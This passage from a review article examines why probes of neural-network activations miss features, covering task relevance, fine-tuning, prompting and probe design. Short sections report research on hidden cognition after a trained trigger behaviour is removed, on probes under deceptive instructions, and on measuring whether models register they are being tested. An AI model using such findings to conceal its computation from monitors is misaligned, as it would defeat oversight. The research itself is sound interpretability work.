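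Two things limit what this comparison can show. First, the automatic tense labels agreed with those of an established benchmark only 89% of the time, so the past-tense dataset probably contained some present-tense verbs. Second, nobody knows how much the ordinary task needs tense, and Ravichander and colleagues themselves point out that the real requirements of such datasets are hard to establish. If the task hardly needs tense, then the relevance of tense differs little between the paired networks, and we would expect similar scores.

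The third limit is that a feature held constant during training differs from one that varies but is irrelevant to the task. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, the irrelevant features varied between images and could interfere with the answer, so training could improve a network by suppressing them. A network that sees only past-tense verbs has little to gain from suppressing tense. This difference may partly explain why colour and shape faded and tense did not, although neither study tests it.

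### A letter that never matters

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment in which the irrelevant feature did vary. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long. The network had to predict whether the two strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings and probed for whether a string contained a c.

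In the condition Ravichander and colleagues call noise, c appeared in a random half of the strings and had no connection with the answer. A classifier trained on vectors from a 200-unit encoder detected c with 90.3% accuracy in this condition, 93.6% when c was tied to the first letter of the premise, 91.1% when it was tied to the first letters of both strings, and 100% when it was tied to the answer. Always guessing the more common class gave 50.2%. The network solved its main task perfectly in every condition. They use the term incidental encoding for cases where a network encodes a feature that its task doesn't require.

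Accuracy on the main task stayed about the same as the encoder size varied from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on c was lower in the smaller encoders, so networks with less capacity kept less of the information the task didn't require. Changing the size of the probe had no such consistent effect.

Adversarial training failed to force c out of the encoder. In this method, a second classifier learns to detect c from the encoder's vectors while the encoder learns to make that classifier fail. In the noise condition, the second classifier ended up below 50% accuracy at every strength of adversarial training tested. Yet a separate classifier trained on the same encoder's vectors still detected c at least 94.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% without adversarial training. The encoder had learned to defeat the classifier it was trained against, but c was still easy to read from its vectors, even though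 the task did not need it.

### The same question in transformers

Neither study used transformers. More recent work on transformers complicates the idea of a feature that the task doesn't need, because a language model predicts a token at every position in a text. A feature may be useless for predicting the next token but useful for predicting a later one.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out why such features appear. They treat a feature as useless at a position if a perfect predictor of the next token could do without it. They then divide the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, into three parts according to how it relates to the activations at one position and layer:

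∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part comes from using those activations to predict the next token, and it is the only part that requires the feature to help with that prediction. The pre-cached part also passes through those activations, but it comes from predictions at later positions, which can read earlier positions through attention. The shared part doesn't pass through them. It can still change them because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others.

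Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and then repeated whichever token had been most frequent. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far does not help predict the next token, but probes could still decode it. They decoded it least well when the researchers removed both indirect routes by which training could produce the feature, by blocking gradients between positions and using separate weights for the two parts of the sequence.

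Rofin and colleagues found the same in a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares better than chance but less accurately than the squares that mattered, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues then repeated the training run and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the encoding of a square towards its final form. For the useless squares, the 95% confidence interval for the direct part ran from −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero. The intervals for the other two parts were entirely positive, at 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for sharing.

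A probe is more likely to miss a feature that the model computes if it is applied to a deep layer, at a token where the feature doesn't affect what comes next. Rofin and colleagues found a difference in how well probes read a feature, not in whether they can read it at all, but a weak probe or a small sample could turn that difference into a failure to detect the feature.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, probed transformers for features they had not been trained to report. The transformers read permutations, which are lists of the numbers from 1 to n in some order, and learned to report properties such as how many numbers are followed by a smaller one. Each was trained on between one and 16 properties, always for the same number of steps. Linear probes then predicted 16 properties left out of training, and were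 scored by R², the share of the variation in a property that the probe explains.

Training on a single property left the properties the task did not need about as readable as they were in untrained networks, with average scores of 0.207 and 0.215 respectively. Training on more properties made the unneeded ones more readable. The score rose to 0.308 with eight training properties and was 0.301 with 16. In a similar experiment with integers, the score rose from 0.200 after one task to 0.371 after 16.

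The reason for the rise is less clear. Some of the untrained properties are closely related mathematically to trained ones, and a larger training set is more likely to include a related property. Part of the gain may come from these relationships rather than from diversity itself. The rise also didn't appear in the simpler, non-transformer networks that Meng and colleagues trained on integers.

A feature can also be relevant to every task and still be hard to find. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, which were represented only by ID numbers. Every question depends on the cities' coordinates. When Park trained a network on one kind of question at a time, linear probes could read the coordinates in most cases, but more cleanly for some questions than for others. A network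 trained only to say whether two line segments between cities cross never learned the task, although it did when also trained on any other kind of question. Since the coordinates are relevant to that task, if a probe for them failed on the first network, the cause would be that the network hadn't learned the task.

### How difficulty and relevance combine

In most of these results, an irrelevant feature tends to survive training if it is easy to read from the input, but a network tends not to build one that requires computation. This is because an untrained network already passes on easy features, and training only partly removes them. Probing accuracy for a hard feature is close to chance before training, and will probably stay there unless something in the training favours that feature.

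Tense and the letter c are easy in this sense. Tense often shows in the form of a single verb, and pretrained word vectors already encode much of it. To detect a c, a network only has to keep some trace of one letter. The XOR of two bits is hard, and so is the bracket type in Jiang's networks. The sequences ([ and [( have the same nesting depth but a different innermost bracket, so a network that predicts depth doesn't need to distinguish them. After some brackets have closed, finding the innermost open one requires tracking which are still open. The networks trained on exact depth apparently didn't do this, since the probe for bracket type barely beat chance.

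A feature's difficulty affects how a network represents it, even when the task needs easy and hard features equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a string of bits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report shares of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

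A linear probe could decode the hard feature despite its low share, because the network's own output layer is linear and decodes it without error. But the probe would need large weights to pick up a signal that varies little, and many probes penalise large weights. With few examples or noisy activations, a probe's accuracy is likely to drop first on the hard feature.

The order in which a network learns its features explains part of the gap. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Rarer features also took up less of the variation than common ones of equal difficulty. The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In one experiment, ResNets, a family of image networks, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

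Networks can, however, build hard features they don't need. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, studied image networks on a task where several birds appear on the screen. The correct answer is the direction of the central bird, and the directions of the surrounding birds are a distraction. Probes could hardly read these distracting directions in the first layer, but their accuracy passed 90% by the third and then declined only partly.

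Most of the results come from networks fitted to people's responses, which the distracting birds did influence. However, Jaffe and colleagues also trained networks only to give the right answer, and information about the distractors increased in the middle layers of those networks too. In the fitted networks, the middle layers encoded the directions of the central and surrounding birds in closely aligned ways. Jaffe and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents direction in the same way for all the birds. If so, the computation it needs for one bird also produces the direction of the others, much as shared weights in a transformer compute a feature at positions where it doesn't help. A hard feature can therefore appear even when it is irrelevant to the task, if a relevant feature needs the same computation.

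### When irrelevance can explain a null result

Task irrelevance is a more serious confounder for hard features than for easy ones. In these experiments, irrelevance lowered probe scores for easy features but seldom brought them down to chance, so a researcher who gets a chance score for an easy feature should first suspect the probe, the labels or the choice of layer. For a hard feature, irrelevance alone could produce a chance score, so the researcher can't tell from the score whether the network is unable to compute the feature or its training never favoured it.

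A small representation can lose even easy features if the task doesn't need them, because it has less room for them. Failing to find an irrelevant letter in a ten-unit encoder is therefore weaker evidence about what such networks can learn than the same failure in a 600-unit encoder. Current language models have thousands of units per token, so they should usually keep easy features, though none of these experiments tested networks of that size.

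This account goes further than the studies behind it. In all of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, so they never tested one that was unrelated to the label. They showed that a network may fail to build a hard feature when an easier one is enough. Extending this to irrelevant features relies mainly on the evidence from Jiang's brackets. Ravichander and colleagues didn't compare easy features with hard ones, and their main concern was that people read too much into high probing scores. Their evidence on size comes from a single synthetic task with one type of recurrent encoder.

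How easy a feature is must also be measured independently of the result it is meant to explain. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks preferred the features that were most readable before training. They recommend probing untrained networks to predict which features a network might use, which takes little compute. Probing an untrained network can also help interpret a null result. If a probe reads a feature well from random weights but not from the trained network, training has removed or rearranged something, and irrelevance to the task would usually explain only part of the drop. If the probe scores at chance on both, the trained network may never have had to compute the feature.

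In *FactoryBench*, the probe identified the type of robot fault well above chance even on an untrained network, and about as well on Qwen3-4B. Part of that feature is evidently easy to read from the prompt. The rest may take substantial computation, which Qwen3-4B may be unable to do or may not have done on those prompts.

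## What happens to a feature when the task changes

Most of the networks in the previous section learned their task from the start, so a chance score left open whether they could ever have computed the feature. Researchers more often probe models that first learned from large amounts of text and then changed task through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) or a prompt. If a probe could read a feature before the change, the model had it then. A low score afterwards may mean that the change erased the feature, weakened it or moved it to other layers. The feature may also still be there but no longer affect the output. The model's behaviour would then suggest that the feature is gone, though a probe may still detect it.

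### Fine-tuning and linguistic features

Four studies from 2020 to 2022 probed BERT and similar transformers for linguistic features before and after fine-tuning. Their findings seem at first to conflict on how much linguistic information fine-tuning removes.

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) report the largest losses in probing accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict each word's part of speech, phrase type and semantic tag. In BERT, accuracy stayed mostly stable up to layer 9 of 12. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to fall at layer 5, and the drops in the upper layers exceeded 35% and 70% respectively.

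Yet the best layer of each fine-tuned model lost less than 2%. Someone who probed only the top of a fine-tuned XLNet might conclude that it no longer encoded parts of speech, although a probe a few layers down could predict them almost as accurately as before. The feature also became concentrated in fewer units. When XLNet was fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering task, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 94.7% using the most informative 5% of its units, but from 91.2% to 10.3% using the least informative 5%.

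In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found much smaller losses. They fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words), then used small neural probes to test for eight linguistic features. Most scores fell by between half a point and two points, while two fine-tuning runs from the same starting model could differ by about 0.7. A few drops were clearly larger, up to 2.9 points. But an untrained BERT scored 6 to 41 points lower than the pretrained one, so fine-tuning had removed very little by comparison.

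*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) reports that whether fine-tuning raised or lowered probing accuracy depended on both the fine-tuning task and the probing task. One probe was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. Fine-tuning on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, raised this probe's accuracy in the upper half of BERT's layers by 4.7 points. Fine-tuning on SST-2, where the model judges whether film reviews are positive, lowered it by 4.6 points. The pattern was the same in RoBERTa and in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

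Those figures come from probes on the first token, which the model uses for classification. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead, the gain in BERT shrank to 1.5 points. In RoBERTa, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence after fine-tuning on CoLA. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from information the model already held at other tokens and gathered at the first token after fine-tuning. The losses from SST-2 shrank less, to 3.2 points in BERT. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning had removed the information or only put it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

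### Dataset size and relevance

The fourth study, *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022), points to a cause that the other three did not control for. GLUE's datasets differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five of them, first in full and then on small samples. They also used the swapped-words probe, which scored 83.2% on BERT's last layer before fine-tuning. These are the changes in its accuracy there, in percentage points:

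| Fine-tuning task | Full training set | Change, full set | Change, 7,000 examples | Change, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −2.3 |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
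| Does one sentence imply the other? (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −3.1 |

After fine-tuning on all of QQP, the probe scored 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. MRPC is nearly the same task, so word order should be about equally relevant to both, but fine-tuning on MRPC lowered the probe's accuracy by only 3.9 points.

The number of weight updates mattered more than the variety of examples. Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated the QQP and MNLI experiments with the same number of updates for every sample size, equal to one pass through the full dataset. The scores for large and small samples were then within three points of each other. On QQP, probing accuracy was 73.3% after one pass and fell further, to 54.1%, after five.

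The length of training may explain one of Durrani and colleagues' findings better than what the tasks need. They found that linguistic features survived in the upper layers after fine-tuning on three of their tasks, including MRPC and RTE, and faded after the other three, SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. They concluded that linguistic features are more important for the first group. But RTE and MNLI are both inference tasks, and RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, compared with MNLI's 393,000.

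Relevance still seems to have had some effect. With 7,000 examples each, CoLA raised the score by 6.1 points and MNLI lowered it by 8.8. Word order is relevant to judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and CoLA was the only one of the five tasks that made swapped words easier to detect. Merchant and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since fine-tuning on dependency parsing improved their probe for phrase structure by 4.4 points and weakened most of the probes for meaning. The number of updates seems to limit how much a feature's readability can change, while relevance influences whether it rises or falls. However, none of the four studies measured how much each task needs each feature, so this interpretation rests mostly on the few pairs of tasks and features where the connection is obvious.

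A feature may also be relevant to the task and still disappear from the upper layers, because the network uses it in lower layers and does not need it after that. When Durrani and colleagues removed RoBERTa's top six layers, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 84.4%, but removing the bottom six lowered it to 61.6%. They connect this with the linguistic features in the lower layers. The result is weak evidence for that connection, because removing those layers also removes everything else they compute.

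The results for BERT on natural language inference are the hardest to reconcile. Merchant and colleagues' probe for parts of speech lost 0.2 points, while Mehrafarin and colleagues' probe for swapped words lost 19.5. One likely reason is that a word's part of speech is a local feature, whereas detecting a swap takes information from the whole sentence. The studies also used different probes and training lengths. The test sentences may matter too, because Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations much less on Wikipedia sentences than on inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. Testing a probe on sentences unlike the task's inputs can therefore make a feature look better preserved than it is on the task itself.

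Merchant and colleagues also point out that models fine-tuned on inference and question answering often rely on shortcuts, such as the number of words two sentences share, rather than on syntax. Yet syntax could still be read from the models' activations. A model can evidently keep encoding a feature that it makes little use of in its new task, at least through fine-tuning of this length.

Further training can also reverse some of the changes. When Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, the swapped-words score ended up about the same as after fine-tuning on CoLA alone. Fine-tuning on MRPC after QQP didn't restore the score. They conclude that recovery depends on the two datasets having similar sizes. But MRPC lowers this score even when it is the only fine-tuning task, so it was unlikely to restore the feature. Retraining the QQP model on CoLA would have been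 a better test. Even when the score recovers, the model may have relearned the feature from new examples rather than kept it in a hidden form.

### A trigger that stopped mattering

Most language tasks make some use of parts of speech or word order, so fine-tuning seldom makes these features strictly irrelevant. In the forum post *An experiment on hidden cognition*, Olli Järviniemi (2024) built a feature that could be made relevant and then irrelevant, to test whether a model that has learned to stop reacting to something in its prompt still encodes it.

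Each prompt gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, a user's profile and asked for a short description of a topic, such as light. A decision tree determined whether the profile counted as a trigger:

- For employed men, the trigger was a doctorate.
- For unemployed men, it was being married.
- For women with a premium account, it was a secure connection.
- For women without one, it was any age other than 45.

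Järviniemi chose a complicated rule because a linear probe is unlikely to predict it perfectly unless the model has computed it. Half the profiles in the data satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

Before fine-tuning, the best probe scored 74%. The separate fields explain this score, since women met the rule more often than men and a probe for gender was 100% accurate at several layers. Järviniemi then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples to include a form of the word "surprise" in its description whenever the profile met the rule. The model did this correctly about 99% of the time, and a probe for whether the profile met the rule reached 100% at layer 13.

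Fine-tuning on ordinary descriptions for every profile then made the trigger irrelevant. About 200 examples were enough to remove the behaviour almost completely, but the probe still scored about 90%. After 10,000 examples, the probe averaged about 85% over two runs.

In the first half of the experiment, task relevance clearly produced a feature, because the same weights that had encoded only the rule's inputs came to encode its answer. The second half shows that the feature remained after the behaviour was gone. Järviniemi nevertheless calls the experiment "quite uninformative". A score that stayed at 100% would have shown unambiguously that the model was still computing the trigger, but it isn't clear what a score of 90% means.

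A probe accuracy of 90% could mean that the model has lost the feature as defined or that it has only weakened it. Suppose a model lost the feature because it no longer checked the last condition for one of the four groups, though it still handled the other three perfectly, and the probe guessed the likelier answer for that group. By a calculation that isn't in the post but uses the frequencies in the data, the probe would score between 89% and 93%, depending on the group. The probe could get the same score on a model that still computed the whole rule but stored the answer more faintly.

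Järviniemi also probed for individual fields and branches of the tree, but found the results messy. Llama already does some computation on a user's age and gender, and more on some fields than others, so there was no clean baseline. Järviniemi concludes that meaningless invented properties would have worked better. The experiment also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The results might differ if all the weights could change.

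### Silent outputs in a small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough that they could trace a feature's contribution exactly. The network compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs the 16. Each number represents one feature, and each feature is present in 10% of inputs. After the network learned this task, they penalised its output for one feature, B, until that output was almost always zero. In the main experiments, B shared an axis in the compressed space with another feature, A, which pointed in the opposite direction.

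In the first version they froze the part of the network that compresses the input, so only the readout could change. B's output then detected B with an AUC of 0.505, no better than guessing. Restoring only the output's bias to its earlier value raised the AUC to 0.815. The output unit returns zero whenever its total is negative, and training had pushed the total below zero whether or not B was present. The totals still differed between inputs with and without B, and restoring the bias let that difference affect the output again. The recovery was partial, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The compressed vector had to keep B because that part of the network was frozen, but the result does show that an output can return zero while the feature is still readable from the vector that feeds it.

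When Samanta and colleagues let the whole network train, B's contribution to the compressed vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931, so the network had kept some of B even though the linear probe alone would have suggested that it had deleted it. Adding a small amount of random noise lowered the flexible probe's AUC to 0.502, which shows that the remaining trace of B was weak and easily disrupted. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't say whether fine-tuning had removed a feature or made it unreadable to a linear probe, but in this case a second kind of probe could distinguish the two.

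Samanta and colleagues also found out why B shrank. They trained the network on its other 15 outputs alone, with no penalty or reward for B's own output, and B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. They then repeated this with B set to zero in every training input, and its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. The other outputs were therefore responsible, but only when B varied. If the rest of the network stays fixed and B is independent of the other features, the error on the other outputs is

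L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

Here v is B's contribution to the compressed vector, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The second term is never negative, because B carries no information about the other features and can only disturb their reconstruction. Training therefore shrinks whatever part of v the other outputs respond to. If B never varies, σ² is zero and the second term no longer causes v to shrink.

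The previous section left unexplained why irrelevant colours and shapes faded during training but tense, which the researchers had held constant, did not. In this network too, irrelevant features fade when they vary but not when they are held constant. However, the network is far more crowded than a language model, with 16 features sharing four dimensions, so irrelevant features probably interfere more. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models lose features in the same way.

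### When the prompt sets the task

A language model's task can also change while its weights stay the same. Sentiment is relevant to a prompt about a sentence's sentiment, but the next prompt may be about the sentence's topic instead.

In a decoder-only model, the vectors at each token depend only on the text up to that token. A question placed after a passage therefore can't change the passage's vectors, and a feature's relevance to the question can affect only the vectors from the question onwards. If the question comes first, it can also change the passage's vectors.

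In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) put the task first. Each sentence they used had a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five categories of each. They prompted models to classify one of the three and measured how well the activations separated the categories of all three. Their measure, manifold capacity, is roughly the number of categories per dimension that a linear classifier could tell apart. It is close to what a linear probe tests, but it is not a probing accuracy.

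When Kirsanov and colleagues averaged the vectors over the sentence, worked examples of one task made the categories of all three tasks easier to separate in the middle layers, most of all for the task in the examples. At the last token, where the model prepares its answer, extra examples of a different task made a feature's categories easier to separate in the earlier layers but harder in the later ones. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input instead of words, reduced the separation of unneeded features even more. A feature that the prompt doesn't require is therefore most likely to be hard to read in a late layer at the last token, which is a common place to probe.

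The question can also change the form a feature takes. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was given a text about three people who each did something on a different date, and had to complete a sentence with one of their names. When the question was who came first, the dates formed a circle in the activations at the last token, with December next to January. When the question was about the season or the temperature, the dates formed separate clusters.

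The question came last, so the vectors at the date tokens were identical for every question. A probe for the exact day might do well at those tokens but worse at the last token when the question only requires a season. This is a prediction from Tiblias and colleagues' result, since they compared shapes and did not run that probe.

Järviniemi describes an informal check of a related case in a comment under the post. The model had to find the median of a short list of numbers. In a second version, the prompt added that the answer would help the user carry out a harmful plan, and the model refused. Probes for the correct median were about equally accurate in both versions, which suggests that the model worked out an answer it did not give. The comment reports no figures. The second version still included the task of finding the median, so the check shows that a feature can be present when the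 output doesn't use it, but not whether it is present when the task doesn't require it.

Other comparisons between prompts don't vary relevance in the right way either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment by Long and colleagues in which a model judged factual statements under truthful, deceptive or neutral instructions. Under all three instructions, linear probes could read the answer the model was going to give. But a model needs its own answer whatever the instructions, so the feature was relevant in every case.

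Researchers also cannot assume that an instruction changes how a model represents its input. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared types of system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, in 14 models. Probes identified the type with 97.8% accuracy on average, compared with 21% by chance, and did well at every layer. But the overall arrangement of the activations changed only at certain layers, and it hardly changed for safety instructions. If a probe can read a feature equally well with and without an instruction to ignore it, the instruction may have had little effect on the model's processing.

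Prompt wording is another confounder. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a common measure of whether models register that they are being tested. Researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then treat the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. Noël kept the task text identical and changed only the framing around it. Directions from the same framings but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction), while directions from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37.

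The framing even determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 in three of the framings that Noël compared. A probe fitted under one prompt may therefore fail under another even when the feature is just as readable there, so a fair comparison needs a new probe for each prompt. It also needs several wordings of each question. In *FactoryBench*, for example, prompts that ask for a diagnosis differ from those that ask for a joint's future position in both wording and relevance, so either could explain a gap in probing accuracy between one prompt of each kind.

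## Features a model uses and a probe still misses

A researcher who explains a null result by arguing that the task gave the model no reason to compute a feature is relying on the probe premise, the assumption that the probe would have found the feature if it were there. That premise has failed even for features that models demonstrably use. The reasons are mostly mundane: the wrong kind of probe, a badly chosen label, the wrong layer, too few examples, or a signal too small to survive preprocessing.

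### A magnitude instead of a sign

A linear probe finds a feature only if the feature pushes the activations in a consistent direction. Many researchers assume that language models represent features this way. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this *linear representation hypothesis*, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. Only the strong version would let a researcher infer from a failed linear probe that a network doesn't use a feature, and it has counterexamples. One is a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, where distance from the centre matters rather than direction.

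A small example shows why a linear probe fails in such cases. Suppose a layer stores a number u along one direction, and u is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. One feature is the sign of u and another is whether its size is 2. A linear probe reads the sign perfectly but can't detect the size, because any nonzero weight puts 2 and −2 at opposite ends of its ranking. The AUC for size is therefore 0.5, and the best weight for logistic regression is zero. The network can still compute the size with two ReLU units, as max(0, u) + max(0, −u), and pass it to the next layer. A probe that also receives u² succeeds too, since u² is 4 when the size is 2 and 1 otherwise.

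*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to try squares and products next. Two models with identical outputs can have final-layer vectors that differ by a linear change of coordinates and a shift, and a good family of probes should read the same features in both. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families made of weighted sums of finitely many fixed functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree have this property. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree one, and degree two adds squares and products.

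Whether a probe detects a feature can depend on the probe's degree. On synthetic parity tasks that need a probe of degree N, probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance for every N from 2 to 8, while probes of degree N scored at least 98.5%. The lower-degree probes couldn't fit even their training examples, so more data would not have helped.

Lee and Kondor also tested a feature of ordinary English, whether a subject and verb agree in number. Agreement depends on the product of the two words' grammatical number, because a plural verb is right with a plural subject and wrong with a singular one. They ran 30 linear probes on each word and trained a second probe on the 60 scores. In three small Pythia language models, a linear second probe reached an AUC of 0.73–0.76, and one that multiplied two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.90–0.96.

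This shows that the information needed to compute agreement was in the activations, but not that Pythia had combined it, because the probe did the multiplication. A more flexible probe can succeed where a simpler one failed without showing that the model computes the feature.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known misleading null result is the OthelloGPT case mentioned earlier, in which linear probes predicted a disc's owner far more accurately than its colour. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never the board itself, yet its top prediction was illegal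 just 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes never had an error rate below 20%, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes on the same model but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. These are the accuracies they report at the best layer:

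| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the likeliest state of each square) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-bit example. Write c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

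c = m × t

A linear probe can read m, and probably t, but not their product. Training separate linear probes on Black's and White's turns would have solved the problem without new labels, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on Black's turns.

The labels that worked are the ones the task needs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Task relevance therefore partly explains the first null result, since the model has little use for colour once it has ownership. But it would have been wrong to conclude from that result that the model doesn't track the board.

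The model also uses this board state. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's directions to change the owner of one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it.

### Before and after the first attention heads

Reading the wrong layer or token strictly breaks the model premise rather than the probe premise, but it is still an experimental error that a researcher has to rule out before attributing low accuracy to the task. Accuracy can change substantially within a single layer. When Nanda and colleagues probed OthelloGPT for whether a square was empty, the probe was 76.8% accurate just before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

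Until the attention heads bring in information from previous moves, the vector for a move can't encode which other squares the players have filled. Probe accuracy at that point therefore can't show whether the model tracks empty squares.

### Too few examples

Even a simple probe can need a lot of data. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes took around 100,000 training samples to converge, and training on only a few hundred might have produced a much worse score from the same activations.

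In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000, 4,000 and 400 sentences. Probes for parts of speech still performed well with less data, but probes that identified which other word each word depends on became significantly less accurate, although the activations were the same. With 400 sentences, these dependencies could look less well encoded than parts of speech simply because a probe needs more examples to learn them.

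Larger probe families make this worse. By Lee and Kondor's formula, a full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Even with 60 inputs, the full quadratic probe in their agreement experiment reached an AUC of only 0.82–0.87, although it included every product that the successful probe could form. It scored at least 0.995 on its training examples, so it had overfitted. A bigger probe may therefore still give a null result because it overfits, even if it can express a feature that the smaller probe could not.

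### Small signals

In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one. The hard feature accounted for very little of the variation in the networks' activations. A researcher is most likely to miss such a feature after simplifying the activations.

A common way to simplify a model's activations is to keep only the top *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. Training the network on more easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

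The hard feature still affected the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's output for the hard feature on every input without changing its output for the easy one. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one, because the activations for its two values are closer together.

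Like difficult features, features that appeared later in the output generally took up less variance in Lampinen and colleagues' transformers, and so did features with only two possible values. The researchers suggest that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, may also miss such features, because their training rewards reconstructing whatever varies most.

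Lee and Kondor found a similar problem when they transferred probes between two synthetic representations that hid an eight-dimensional signal among unrelated variation. When they matched the representations through their principal components, accuracy fell from 99.6% with no unrelated variation to 57.3% with 56 dimensions of it. When they instead kept the directions the probes relied on, accuracy was still 99.1%. If a probe fails on activations compressed to their principal components, the obvious next step is to rerun it on the full activations.

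### The price of a weak probe

Despite these failures, researchers often choose weak probes to avoid the opposite mistake. A flexible probe can learn to compute a feature itself, as the agreement probe did, and its high score then reflects what the probe learned more than what the model encodes.

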